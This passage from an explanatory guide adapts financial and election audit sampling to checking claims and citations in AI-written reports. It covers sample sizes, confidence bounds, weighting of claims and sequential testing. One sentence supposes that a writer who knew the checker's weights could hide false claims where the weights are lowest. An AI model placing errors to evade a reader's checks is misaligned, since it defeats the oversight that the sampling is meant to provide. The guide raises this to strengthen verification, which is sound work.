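Four of the five firms that gave figures plan for no errors, and the sixth firm plans for none or one. Christensen and colleagues put the usual sample size at 22 to 59 items. They suggest that the first firm's lower confidence levels could apply to audits that don't include a separate opinion on the company's controls.

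In November 2023 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed the methods of seven large firms and found similar practices. According to its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, the firms test between 10 and 60 instances of a control that operates many times a day, though they seldom use either extreme. Most plan for no errors. Two firms let their auditors plan for one error by raising the sample from 25 to 40. The AICPA's tables support this, because the upper limits at 90% confidence are close: 8.8% for 25 clean checks and 9.4% for 40 checks with one error. One of the seven firms does not base its sample sizes on any statistical model.

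These samples are small partly because auditors have other evidence. GAO generally uses 90% confidence for tests of controls because its auditors also learn about the controls from interviews, observation and other tests. When testing whether an agency has complied with a law, they may use 80% confidence and 32 items if the agency's controls work, but 95% confidence and 58 items (the formula gives 59) if they don't. The larger sample is the better model for an AI report, which usually has no known controls.

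It is also easy to give other evidence too much credit. In an illustration by the FRC, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from testing controls and so needs only 30% from the sample. If these percentages are probabilities, adding them is a mistake. Under the PCAOB's formula for audit risk, the remaining risk is 40% × 70%, or 28%, not 10%. To reduce it to 10%, the sample would have to provide 75% confidence, which takes 28 clean checks instead of seven at a tolerable error rate of 5%. A reader who gives an AI system credit for checking its own citations should likewise multiply the risks, and should give that credit only if there is some evidence of how well the checks work.

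### Does the length of the text matter?

The formulas so far treat the text as endless. For a text of n items, of which f are wrong, the exact chance that b checks all come out clean is:

P(clean sample) = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of different samples of b items the reader could draw from n. C(n − f, b) is the number of those samples that contain no wrong items. Statisticians call the calculation that uses these counts hypergeometric, and the simpler one binomial. Zipf and Valliant's *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit* describes a function for the statistical software R that computes the sample size both ways.

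The exact formula gives nearly the same upper limit on the error rate as the simpler one. After 30 clean checks in a report of 300 items, the reader can conclude at 95% confidence that at most 27 items (9.0%) are wrong, compared with 9.5% from the simpler formula. The required sample also grows slowly with the population. For a tolerable rate of 5%, 95% confidence and one allowed error, the AICPA gives a sample of 87 for a population of 500, 90 for 1,000 and 93 for 100,000.

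The number of checks needed depends little on the length of the text, because each random check has the same chance of hitting an error whether 30 items in 300 are wrong or 300 in 3,000. A shorter text needs slightly fewer checks because the reader never draws the same item twice, so each clean check raises the error rate among the remaining items more than it would in a longer text. GAO considers this effect small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

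Finding a fixed number of errors is another matter. If exactly one item is wrong, the chance of missing it is (n − b) / n, the share of the text that the reader leaves unchecked. For a 95% chance of finding a single error among 300 items, the reader must check 285 of them. The next table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

| Errors in the text | Checks in a text of 300 items | Checks in a text of 3,000 items |
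|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 2,850 |
| 2 | 233 | 2,329 |
| 10 | 77 | 776 |
| 5% of the items | 54 | 58 |

A text ten times as long needs about ten times as many checks if the number of errors stays the same, but only four more checks if the percentage of errors stays the same.

People who audit elections also need to find a small number of bad items in a large set. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a shortcut for 95% confidence that works on a pocket calculator:

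b ≈ n × (1 − e^(−3/f))

For 300 items, the formula gives about 285 checks if one item has an error and 233 if two do, in line with the exact calculation. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a similar formula for any confidence level.

Sampling is therefore good at showing that errors are not widespread but poor at showing that there are none, so the reader still has to check every statement that could do serious harm.

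Sampling also saves less work when a text is short. The AICPA plan that needs 87 checks in a population of 500 still needs 45 in a population of 50. Some auditors accept much smaller samples. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), from the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG), suggests a minimum of five checks for populations of 20 to 49 items, and 20 for populations of 100 to 199. But if an AI answer has 40 claims, five clean checks can't rule out 13 wrong claims, about a third of the total, even at 90% confidence. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than two of the 40 are wrong, the reader would have to check 31, so it would be simpler to check them all.

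### How far to trust a text that passes

Many readers want to know the probability that a text is reliable, which an upper limit does not give. Bańka and Chudziak calculate this probability for a text that has passed a partial check and call it the predictive value of a pass (PVP).

Their model has two kinds of text. A reliable text contains no false or unsupported claims, and an unreliable one contains exactly f of them. Before checking, the reader has some estimate of the probability that the text is reliable, called the prior. Writing r for the prior and q for the chance that an unreliable text passes, they use Bayes' rule to get:

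PVP = r / (r + (1 − r) × q)

The exact formula above, C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), gives q. In this model the checker makes no mistakes, so reliable texts always pass.

Suppose a reader checks five of the ten claims in a text and starts with a prior of 0.5 that the text is reliable. If unreliable texts contain two false claims, the probability q that an unreliable text passes is 56/252, or 0.22, so the PVP is 0.82. If the text had 70 more claims, all true, and the reader still checked five, q would rise to 0.88 and the PVP would be only 0.53. Five clean checks would then provide almost no information beyond the prior.

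Bańka and Chudziak tested this by simulation, using artificial texts assembled from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people have labelled according to whether text and tables support them. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable texts and ran 20 random audits on each. With two errors and five checks, lengthening the texts from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable texts that passed from 0.220 to 0.880. The share of all texts that passed rose from 0.610 to 0.940, but the PVP fell from 0.820 to 0.532. Results were nearly the same with a second collection, FEVER, which uses only text as evidence.

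Even with five errors in each unreliable text, the PVP fell from 0.997 at 10 claims to 0.581 at 80. Checking more claims helped only a little. For texts with 80 claims and five errors, going from three checks to ten raised the PVP from 0.550 to 0.667.

The PVP fell much less when the number of errors grew with the text. With 20% of the claims wrong in each unreliable text, it fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 as texts grew from 10 to 80 claims. As in the previous table, length matters little when errors are a fixed share of the text, but a great deal when there are only a few. A good AI system may therefore produce the texts that are hardest to audit, because their errors are rare, even if it did not add the true claims to hide anything.

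The model also gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen PVP. The figures below for 10 and 80 claims are from Bańka and Chudziak, who assume a prior of 0.5 and two errors in an unreliable text. The figures for 300 claims come from the same formula.

| Claims in the text | Checks for a PVP of at least 0.8 | Checks for a PVP of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |
| 300 | 150 | 200 |

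At ten minutes each, the checks in the last row would take 25 hours for a PVP of 0.8 and 33 hours for 0.9. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that organisations should either check more as texts get longer or limit their length. Readers can limit the length themselves by asking the AI system for a shorter report.

The PVP needed to accept a text depends on the stakes. If relying on a reliable text brings benefit V and relying on an unreliable one does harm L, accepting a text that has passed is worthwhile when the PVP is at least L / (V + L). If the harm is four times the benefit, this threshold is 0.8. In the simulations, five clean checks were enough to accept the 10-claim text but not the 80-claim one.

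The simulations used assembled texts and a perfect checker, so a text's chance of passing depended only on the number of claims, errors and checks. Their agreement with the formula therefore confirms little beyond the arithmetic. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that claims in real texts differ in importance and that errors may be correlated.

The fixed prior of 0.5 is also questionable, since a longer text has more opportunities for error. If an AI system gets 1% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, then 90% of its 10-claim texts are error-free, but only 45% of its 80-claim texts and 5% of its 300-claim texts are. If a reader checks 30 claims in a 300-claim text and finds no errors, the chance that the whole text is error-free rises from 5% to just 7%, because the other 270 claims are as likely to be wrong as before. If a text must be error-free to count as reliable, almost every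 long report is unreliable. For most purposes it is more useful to ask whether the error rate is tolerable.

### What "95% confidence" means

The audit calculation needs no prior. It limits how often the reader will accept bad texts, however common they are, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular text is good. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same point about this upper limit, which it uses for software that detects AI-written text.

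Auditors often blur the distinction. Under the FRC's definition, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that a balance is not materially misstated, but the sample alone doesn't establish that probability.

For example, suppose that 10% of the claims are wrong in 900 of 1,000 AI reports, and 1% are wrong in the other 100. A reader checks 22 random claims in each report and accepts the reports with no errors, which is the plan for a tolerable error rate of 10% at 90% confidence. About 89 of the 900 bad reports pass, which is fewer than 1 in 10, as the plan intends. About 80 of the 100 good reports also pass, so more than half of the accepted reports are bad, despite the 90% confidence level. If half of the 1,000 reports had been good, only about 11% of the accepted ones would be bad.

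A PVP answers the reader's question more directly, but it is only as reliable as its prior. In the 80-claim example with two errors and five checks, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the PVP from 0.53 to 0.91, because the checks add little to what the reader already believed. Someone who has audited many reports from the same system can base the prior on those results. Without such a record, it's safer to report the number of checks, the number of errors and the upper limit, and let readers apply their own priors.

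### When errors come in clusters

Errors in an AI report may be clustered. If the system misunderstands a paper, every claim that cites it may be wrong. Clustering doesn't change the exact formula for a simple random sample of claims. The reader is equally likely to draw any set of b items, so the formula depends only on how many items are wrong.

Random sampling of claims can be slow, however, because much of the work of a support check is opening a source and getting familiar with it. Picking a few sources and checking every claim that cites them can save time, but the result then depends on how the errors cluster by source.

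Consider a report with 300 claims and 60 sources, each cited for five claims. Thirty claims are wrong. One reader draws 30 claims at random, while another draws six sources at random and checks all five claims for each. Both check 30 claims, but their chances of missing every error differ:

| Where the 30 errors are | 30 random claims | All claims from six random sources |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 30 sources | 4% | 1% |
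| All five claims from six sources | 4% | 52% |

Checking whole sources works slightly better when errors are spread out but fails badly when they cluster. The reader doesn't know in advance which pattern the report has.

Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview everyone in a few households, and they use an approximate formula for how many independent checks such a sample is worth:

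Effective sample size = b / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of claims per source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in claims from the same source. ρ is 0 if one wrong claim reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all the claims from a source are right or wrong together. With five claims per source and a correlation of 0.3, 60 checks give as much information as 60 / 2.2, or about 27, independent checks. If all 60 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is then about 10%, not 4.9%. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the figure for a real report could be much higher or lower.

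Checking whole sources can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose it takes six minutes to open and skim a source and four minutes to check each claim. In five hours, a reader can check either 30 claims from different sources or 55 claims from 11 sources. If the correlation between claims from the same source is 0.3, the 55 checks give only as much information as 25 independent checks, so checking 30 claims from different sources is better. If the correlation is 0.1, they give as much as 39, so checking whole sources is better. The two methods are equally informative at a correlation of about 0.2.

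A reader who doesn't want to guess the correlation can treat each source as one item and count it as wrong if any of its claims is wrong. Suppose the reader draws 12 of the 60 sources at random, checks all 60 of their claims and finds no errors. The exact formula, with n = 60 and b = 12, then gives an upper limit of 11 sources with errors at 95% confidence. Each source has five claims, so at most 55 of the 300 claims (18%) are wrong. That limit is nearly four times as high as the one from 60 random claims, but it holds however the errors cluster.

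Clustering also matters when judging an AI system instead of a single report. Checking sixty random claims from one report reveals little about the system's other reports, which may cover easier subjects or use better sources. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* similarly warns that test documents that share an author or come from related prompts may not count as independent. To estimate a system's error rate, it is better to check a few claims in each of many reports than many claims in a few.

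## How should the checks be divided when some claims matter more?

The calculations so far count every wrong claim equally, whether the error is in a dose or a publication year. This can hide the most important error. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, prompted a model to falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions while changing as little else as possible. In one answer, the model changed Geronimo from an Apache leader to a Sioux leader. A common factuality score, the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports, fell by only about 5–7%.

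One invoice in a ledger may be worth more than a hundred others, so auditors give larger amounts a higher chance of being checked. The same method works for claims if the reader can give each claim a weight.

### From materiality to tolerable misstatement

An error is usually considered material if it would change a reasonable user's decision. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey for the US National Research Council, adopts the US Financial Accounting Standards Board definition on which this test is based. Materiality applies to the financial statements as a whole, but auditors test one account at a time, and several errors that are each too small to matter can be material together. The PCAOB therefore has the auditor consider how much misstatement one account could contain before the financial statements would be materially wrong, taking into account possible misstatements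 in other accounts. This amount is the account's tolerable misstatement. If the auditor samples only part of an account, the amount for that part should ordinarily be lower, because the rest of the account may also contain errors.

Suppose customers owe a company $650,000, and an error of $50,000 would be material. The auditor might set tolerable misstatement at $35,000 for these debts and $30,000 for the part to be sampled.

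One customer owes $50,000. If that debt doesn't exist, the error alone exceeds what the auditor can tolerate, so the auditor shouldn't leave checking it to chance. The PCAOB requires auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and gives items like this as an example. These items are not part of the sample. The auditor adds any errors in them to the total error without scaling them up, and finding them correct is no evidence about the other balances.

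The auditor may also divide the remaining items into groups of similar items, or strata, and sample each group separately. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the number of checks. For instance, if one group contains only balances below $1,000, none can be overstated by more than $1,000, so the auditor can check fewer of them and spend the time on larger balances.

### Sampling dollars instead of balances

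Monetary unit sampling takes this idea further by treating each dollar as an item. The auditor draws dollars at random and checks the balance each one belongs to, so a $9,000 balance is ten times as likely to be checked as a $900 one.

In the example, 400 customers owe the remaining $600,000, and none of them owes as much as $10,000. The auditor lists the balances with a running total, then divides the tolerable misstatement by a confidence factor to get the sampling interval. For a clean sample at 95% confidence the factor is about 3, so the interval is $30,000 / 3, or $10,000. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 10,000, here 6,200, and selects the balances that contain dollar 6,200, dollar 16,200, dollar 26,200 and so on. These are the first eight entries:

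| Entry | Balance | Running total | Chance of selection | Dollar selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | $2,400 | 24% | – |
| 2 | $900 | $3,300 | 9% | – |
| 3 | $7,800 | $11,100 | 78% | 6,200 |
| 4 | $350 | $11,450 | 3.5% | – |
| 5 | $5,150 | $16,600 | 51.5% | 16,200 |
| 6 | $9,200 | $25,800 | 92% | – |
| 7 | $1,200 | $27,000 | 12% | 26,200 |
| 8 | $4,000 | $31,000 | 40% | – |

Entry 6 was not selected, even though it is the largest and 92 of every 100 starting points would have included it. Any balance of $10,000 or more would be certain to be selected, so auditors remove such balances beforehand and examine them separately.

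The whole ledger yields 60 selections. The factor of 3 is the same as in attribute sampling, so if all 60 are correct, we can be 95% confident that at most 4.9% of the dollars are wrong. That is about $29,200, just under the tolerable $30,000.

Drawing 60 customers with equal chances would give a much weaker result. A clean sample would again show that at most 4.9% of the balances, or about 19, are wrong. But those 19 could be among the largest, and if each were close to $10,000, the total error could be about $190,000.

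Selection by value also suits how errors occur in practice. The National Research Council survey describes a study of 55 sets of customer debts and 26 inventories, which found that larger items were more likely to be wrong. The median error rate was 2.4% for the debts and 15.4% for the inventories, although an accounting firm had supplied these data sets because they contained many errors.

The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. A customer listed at $350 who really owes $9,000 has only a 3.5% chance of selection, and one listed at zero cannot be selected.

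### When an item is only partly wrong

A balance can be partly wrong. If the ledger lists $1,200 and the customer owes $900, the error is $300, or 25% of the listed amount. Auditors call this share the taint.

Suppose two of the 60 selected balances are wrong, with taints of 50% and 25%. Each selection stands for $10,000, so the auditor's best estimate of the total error is $5,000 + $2,500, or $7,500. This is well below $30,000, but it doesn't account for sampling risk. Counting both balances as entirely wrong gives an upper limit of 10.1% of the dollars, or $60,700, even though both were partly right.

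The usual solution is the Stringer bound, which adds each error to the limit in proportion to its taint:

Stringer bound = Y × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × t₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × t₂ + …]

Y is the total value from which the auditor sampled. u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the upper limits from attribute sampling for a sample with no errors, one error and two errors. t₁ is the largest taint, t₂ the next largest, and so on. For 60 checks at 95% confidence, the limits are 4.87%, 7.66% and 10.12%, so the calculation is:

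4.87% + (2.79% × 0.5) + (2.46% × 0.25) = 6.88%

Multiplying this by $600,000 gives about $41,300. The auditor cannot accept the account at 95% confidence, even though the best estimate of the error is a quarter of the tolerable amount. A sampling interval calculated for a sample with no errors leaves almost no room for any, so an auditor who expects a few should use a shorter interval from the start.

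Kenneth Stringer developed the method at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University. According to Tucker (1994), the firm adopted Stringer's sampling plan in 1962. Standard survey methods worked poorly for auditors when a sample contained no errors. Some gave a different estimate for each such sample, depending on which correct balances the auditor drew, and others gave a margin of error of zero. Stringer argued that all error-free samples of a given size should lead to the same conclusion.

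### How reliable is the Stringer bound?

Auditors have used the Stringer bound for decades without a proof that it always achieves its stated confidence. The National Research Council survey found no intuitive explanation of the formula in the auditing literature.

*Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) summarises what mathematicians had proved about the Stringer bound by then. If every wrong item is wrong by its full value, the bound equals the attribute-sampling limit and is reliable for any sample size. For partial errors, Peter Bickel proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, the bound holds with a probability of at least (1 − α)^(n+1), where α is the stated risk and n is the number of checks. For 60 checks at a stated confidence of 95%, this guarantees a probability of only 4.4%. Pap and van Zuijlen proved that the bound is cautious in large samples at any confidence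 level above 50%. They also found an example in which it falls short of the stated confidence, but their large-sample result predicts such failures only at levels below 50%, which an auditor would not use.

For samples of ordinary size, the main evidence comes from simulations, which suggest that the bound is too high. In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020) drew 1,000 samples from each of many artificial ledgers. When all errors were overstatements, a nominal 95% Stringer bound usually covered the true error in 99% to 100% of samples. The excess was largest when errors were rare and small. With 100 checks, 2% of records wrong and taints of 10% to 30%, the average bound was 3.9 times the benchmark, which was the 95th percentile of the error estimates. With 500 checks, 10% of records wrong and taints of 50% to 70%, it was 1.08 times the benchmark.

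A bound that is too high raises the risk of incorrect rejection. But the bound isn't always conservative. When some balances were too low, a version that offsets these understatements against overstatements had coverage as low as 68%.

Berger and colleagues propose a replacement, based on empirical likelihood, that adapts to the errors in the sample. In the case where the Stringer bound averaged 3.9 times the benchmark, theirs averaged 1.2 times. However, its coverage fell to about 86% in some small samples where a few errors were total, and it gives no result for a sample with no errors. In the example with taints of 50% and 25%, the simpler of their two formulas gives about $20,800, which would let the auditor accept the account. That is lower than the $29,200 limit for a sample with no errors. Finding errors should not make an account look safer, so this method is a poor choice for samples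 with few errors.

Pap and van Zuijlen favour a method called "my dollar right or wrong". When the auditor finds a balance with a 25% taint, a random draw counts the selected dollar as wrong with a probability of 25%. Every dollar is then wholly right or wholly wrong, so the limits from attribute sampling apply exactly. But two auditors with the same evidence can reach different conclusions. In the example, there is a 37.5% chance that neither error counts, in which case the limit is $29,200 and the account passes.

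A newer method avoids the extra draw. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) studied the limits it produces in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, but the reliability of those limits was still a conjecture. In July 2026 Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture for every sample size, as Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*.

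To find an upper limit, Gaffke's method adds one imaginary observation that is entirely wrong. It then gives all the observations random weights that add up to 1, and finds the value that the weighted average stays below 95% of the time. If every error is total, the result matches attribute sampling. In the example, Gaffke's method gives 6.4%, or about $38,400, somewhat less than the Stringer bound. The formulas suggest that the older Stringer bound is so cautious because, instead of setting one 95% limit for the total as Gaffke's method does, it amounts to a sum of separate 95% limits, one for each step in the size of the taints, as if the worst happened at every step at once.

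| Method | Upper limit in the example | Reliability | Works for a clean sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count both errors as total | $60,700 | Proved | Yes |
| Stringer | $41,300 | Proved for large samples, otherwise simulated | Yes |
| Berger and colleagues | $20,800 | Sometimes too low in small samples | No |
| My dollar right or wrong | $29,200, $46,000 or $60,700, by chance | Proved | Yes |
| Gaffke | $38,400 | Proved | Yes |

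*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) tested Gaffke's method on observations scored 0, ½ or 1, which would also suit citations that are right, partly wrong or wrong. With 30 observations, the method's 95% interval covered the true average at least 95.4% of the time. Student's t, the standard textbook interval, covered it 31% of the time in the worst case. Abraham also provides a free web page that does the calculation.

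Gaffke's limits may still be open to improvement. Ming and colleagues found a slightly stronger version of the test, but it does not yet give generally tighter limits. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that any better method would have to change how some samples rank from least to most worrying.

The proof also assumes independent draws, which selection at a fixed interval only approximates. An auditor can satisfy the assumption by drawing 60 separate random numbers between 1 and 600,000, and counting a balance twice if two of the numbers fall within it.

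### Giving weights to claims

Claims have no recorded value, which is a possible objection to this approach. According to a 1974 article described in the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, an annotated list that accompanies the National Research Council survey, one weakness of such plans is that they do not apply to items without a dollar value.

Election auditors have since used the method without dollar values. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes audits that select batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain. That maximum serves the same purpose as the recorded dollar value in a financial audit. The method therefore needs only a limit on how much harm each item can do, which a weight can provide.

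Choosing the weights is harder. The table compares four possible sources for them. The first three are suggestions, and the last adapts a method that researchers use to score AI answers.

| Basis for the weight | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conclusions that rest on the claim | Two readers can count and compare | Ignores what is at stake in each conclusion |
| Loss if the claim is false | Closest to money, so errors can be added up | Needs estimates that the reader may not have |
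| The reader's ranking | Quick, and fits the reader's own decision | Gives an order, not amounts |
| Number of AI models that make the same claim | Software can do it | Measures how common a claim is |

Weighting a claim by the number of conclusions that depend on it works well for a report that builds an argument. If six recommendations depend on one market forecast, that forecast deserves a high weight. But this method can give too little weight to a claim about a fatal drug interaction, which might support only one sentence.

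For a reader who has to make a decision, the best way to weight claims, in principle, is by the loss if each one is false. This is what materiality is meant to capture, and a claim with twice the weight would then do twice the harm if false. The estimates can be rough, since a weight of 8 instead of 10 hardly affects the result. But losses don't always add up. Two false claims about the same drug may do no more harm than one if either would lead the reader to take it.

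*MAD-Fact* (2025) takes the fourth approach, giving a fact more weight the more often it appears in reference answers from several expert models. That may suit a general test of models, but it would be a bad way to choose which citations to check. A false claim found in only one report would appear in few or no reference answers and so get the lowest weight.

Ranking the claims by importance is the easiest method for most readers. Ranking 300 claims by hand at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, as long as five checks, so using a model could save time. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the user's question, regardless of whether it was true. However, the model labelled 39% of the claims in answers to open-ended questions as vital. At that rate, a 300-claim report would have 117 vital claims, which would take almost 20 hours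 to check. A reader who uses a model to rank claims should set a maximum number of vital claims and tell the model what decision depends on them.

### The same 30 checks, with weights

Suppose the reader with a 300-claim report and time for 30 checks is deciding whether to take the drug it describes. Five claims, such as the dose and the main trial result, could each change the decision alone, so each gets a weight of 100. Another 45 claims support the conclusions and get 10 each. The remaining 250 are background and get 1 each. The weights add up to 1,200.

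The reader decides that errors with a total weight of 100 would be material. Some of the report's claims have no citation and are not on the list, so the reader sets aside 16 for errors in those and uses the remaining 84 as the tolerable misstatement for the cited claims. Each of the five key claims has a weight above 84, so the reader checks all five. The other 295 claims have a total weight of 700. The interval is 84 / 3, or 28, and dividing 700 by 28 gives 25 selections, for a total of 30 checks.

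Each supporting claim has a 36% chance of selection and each background claim a 3.6% chance. On average the sample will contain 16 supporting claims and nine background claims. If all 25 checks are clean, the upper limit is 11.3% of 700, or 79, which is within the tolerable 84.

Here is how much weight could still be wrong, at 95% confidence, after 30 clean checks under three different plans:

| Plan | Largest total weight that could be wrong | Worst case |
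|---|---|---|
| 30 claims with equal chances | 720 | All five key claims and 22 supporting claims |
| Five key claims, then 25 others with equal chances | 310 | 31 supporting claims |
| Five key claims, then 25 others in proportion to weight | 79 | Any mix with this total weight |

Checking the key claims in full provides much of the improvement and requires no arithmetic, so a reader who uses only one part of this method should use that one. Weighted selection then cuts the remaining limit by about three quarters.

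Taints work for claims too. If a source supports only a weaker version of a claim, the reader might count the claim as half wrong. The reader should also settle this rule in advance, and should not let errors cancel out, so a claim that understates one study doesn't make up for a claim that overstates another.

Suppose one of the 25 sampled claims is half wrong. The limit rises from 79 to 101 with the Stringer bound or 96 with Gaffke's method, and the report fails either way. These limits are the same whether the claim is a supporting one with a weight of 10 or a background one with a weight of 1. The background claim counts as much because it had only a 1 in 28 chance of selection, so finding a bad one suggests that there are many more.

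### What happens if a weight is wrong

One background claim is that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. The reader gives it a weight of 1, then learns that they have kidney disease. The claim should have had a weight of 100 for this reader.

With a weight of 1, the claim had a 3.6% chance of being checked, whereas the right weight would have made a check certain. An ordinary random sample of 30 claims would have given it a 10% chance, so for this claim a bad weight was worse than no weights. The clean sample's limit is also wrong, because a total of 79 at the old weights could include this claim, and correcting its weight raises the total to 178, more than twice the tolerable amount.

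If the reader instead gives a trivial claim a weight of 100, the mistake adds only one unnecessary check, which takes ten minutes. It therefore makes sense to round weights up when in doubt, as long as only a few claims are in doubt. No claim should have a weight of zero, because the reader would then never draw it. A writer who knew the weights could hide errors by putting false claims where the weights are lowest.

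Readers who can rank claims but don't trust the weights they would assign can instead divide the claims into groups, or strata. With the same 30 checks, a reader could cover all five key claims, 20 of the 45 supporting claims and five of the 250 background claims, choosing at random within each group. If the checks find no errors, the reader can be 95% confident that at most four of the supporting claims are wrong. Nearly half of the background claims could still be wrong, but the reader has decided that these matter little. Each limit has its own 5% risk of being too low, and there is no single figure for the whole report. But another reader can see exactly what each limit covers without accepting someone else's weights.

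The plans above fix the number of checks in advance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines weighted selection with confidence sequences, which let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Errors that matter beyond their weight

A weight measures the harm an error does directly, but an error can also be a sign of other problems. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of each misstatement as well as its size. They should ask whether it came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, and what it implies for the rest of the audit. Fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than an error, even when the amount is small.

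An invented source is the closest equivalent in an AI report. It may not be intended to deceive, but its cause matters for the same reason. A wrong number may come from misreading a real paper, but a paper that doesn't exist can't have been read, so at least one claim in the report has a citation that didn't come from a source.

An invented reference is more worrying when fewer other references have been found to be sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the system wrote its references from memory instead of copying them from search results. Assume that it invents 20% of references when writing from memory, which is close to the lowest rate in the earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues summarised, and 0.1% when copying. If one of the first five references is invented, the chance that the system wrote them from memory rises to 90%. If only one of 30 is invented, the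 chance falls to about 3%, because a system working from memory would probably have invented about six.

That calculation treats every section of the report alike. A system might have searched for sources for most sections but written one from memory, so the reader should check the other references near the invented one before relying on that section. Using software to check that every reference exists would also show whether invented references are confined to one section.

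Errors that all favor the same conclusion are another warning sign. Three small overstatements might matter little even together, but if all three make the drug look better, the reader has reason to doubt the report's conclusion as well as the three claims. The PCAOB has auditors revise their risk assessments when a sample contains more or larger errors than they planned for. The reader could likewise lower the tolerable misstatement, draw a new sample and look outside the report for evidence against the drug.

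## Can a reader stop early, or add checks after seeing the results?

Suppose a reader sets a tolerable error rate of 5% at 95% confidence, and so plans to check 59 claims and accept the report if all of them are correct. One claim is wrong. The reader draws another 59, finds no errors among them and accepts the report.

Adding 59 checks after finding one error in the first 59 raises the risk of incorrect acceptance to 5.6%, even though one error in 118 checks is a good result. A report with 5% of its claims wrong has a 4.8% chance of passing the first 59 checks. It also has a 15.1% chance of showing exactly one error in them, and then a 4.8% chance of passing the next 59, which adds 0.7 percentage points. If the reader had planned 118 checks from the start and allowed one error, the same report would have passed only 1.7% of the time.

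A third batch on the same terms would raise the risk to 5.7%. Other habits do much more damage:

| Rule | Chance that a report with 5% of its claims wrong passes |
|---|---|
| 59 checks, no errors allowed | 4.8% |
| The same, but after exactly one error, draw 59 more and pass if those are clean | 5.6% |
| Pass with no errors in 59 checks, one in 93 or two in 124, whichever comes first | 9.3% |
| Draw batches of 59 until one is clean, up to five batches | 22% |

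The third rule is easy to adopt by accident. It uses three plans from the AICPA's tables, each with a risk below 5% on its own. A reader who moves to the next plan each time the report fails gets three chances to accept a bad report. People who test AI systems face the same problem. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents one testing method, warns that the intervals from many efficient methods may fail if the evaluator keeps watching them and stops when the results look right.

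A reader can add checks after seeing the results if they planned for them in advance. With batches of 61 instead of 59, the reader could draw a second batch after exactly one error and still keep the risk just under 5%. The reader can also safely stop early to reject a report. If the plan allows no errors, the report fails at the first one, whatever the remaining checks would show. If 16.9% of the claims were wrong, as in medical papers, the first error would turn up after about six checks on average.

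### Betting against an error rate

A reader who doesn't want to plan every extension can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often the reader looks at the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% risk of missing the true error rate each time the reader calculates one, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 5% risk in total that any of its intervals misses it.

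One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each check, that the next claim will be right. The odds would be fair if exactly 5% of the claims were wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, the gambler loses money on average. So if the gambler gets rich, that is evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Hendriks (2021) explains this method with financial auditors in mind in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*.

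The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how strong this evidence is. If the bets are fair or unfavourable and the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. In general:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

Here W_t is the gambler's wealth after t checks, starting from 1, and α is the accepted risk. Because Ville's inequality includes the words "for some t", it covers the whole history of the bets, including the moment when the wealth was highest. The reader can therefore stop at any time.

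Suppose the gambler stakes 60% of their wealth on each check. At fair odds for a 5% error rate, a winning stake of $0.60 returns $0.60 / 0.95, or about $0.632. A correct claim therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.032, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4. The reader can conclude that the error rate is below 5% once the wealth reaches $20.

To get an interval, the reader runs a separate game against every candidate error rate, each with its own dollar and its own fair odds. The upper limit is the highest rate that the reader hasn't yet ruled out. In this example, claim 20 is wrong and the others are right:

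| Checks | Errors so far | Wealth in the game against 5% | Upper limit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | $1.81 | 22.2% |
| 20 | 1 | $0.72 | 22.2% |
| 59 | 1 | $2.43 | 10.4% |
| 97 | 1 | $7.91 | 6.5% |
| 127 | 1 | $20.11 | 5.0% |

The gambler loses money on the error at check 20, but the upper limit stays at 22.2% because the reader had already ruled out every higher error rate.

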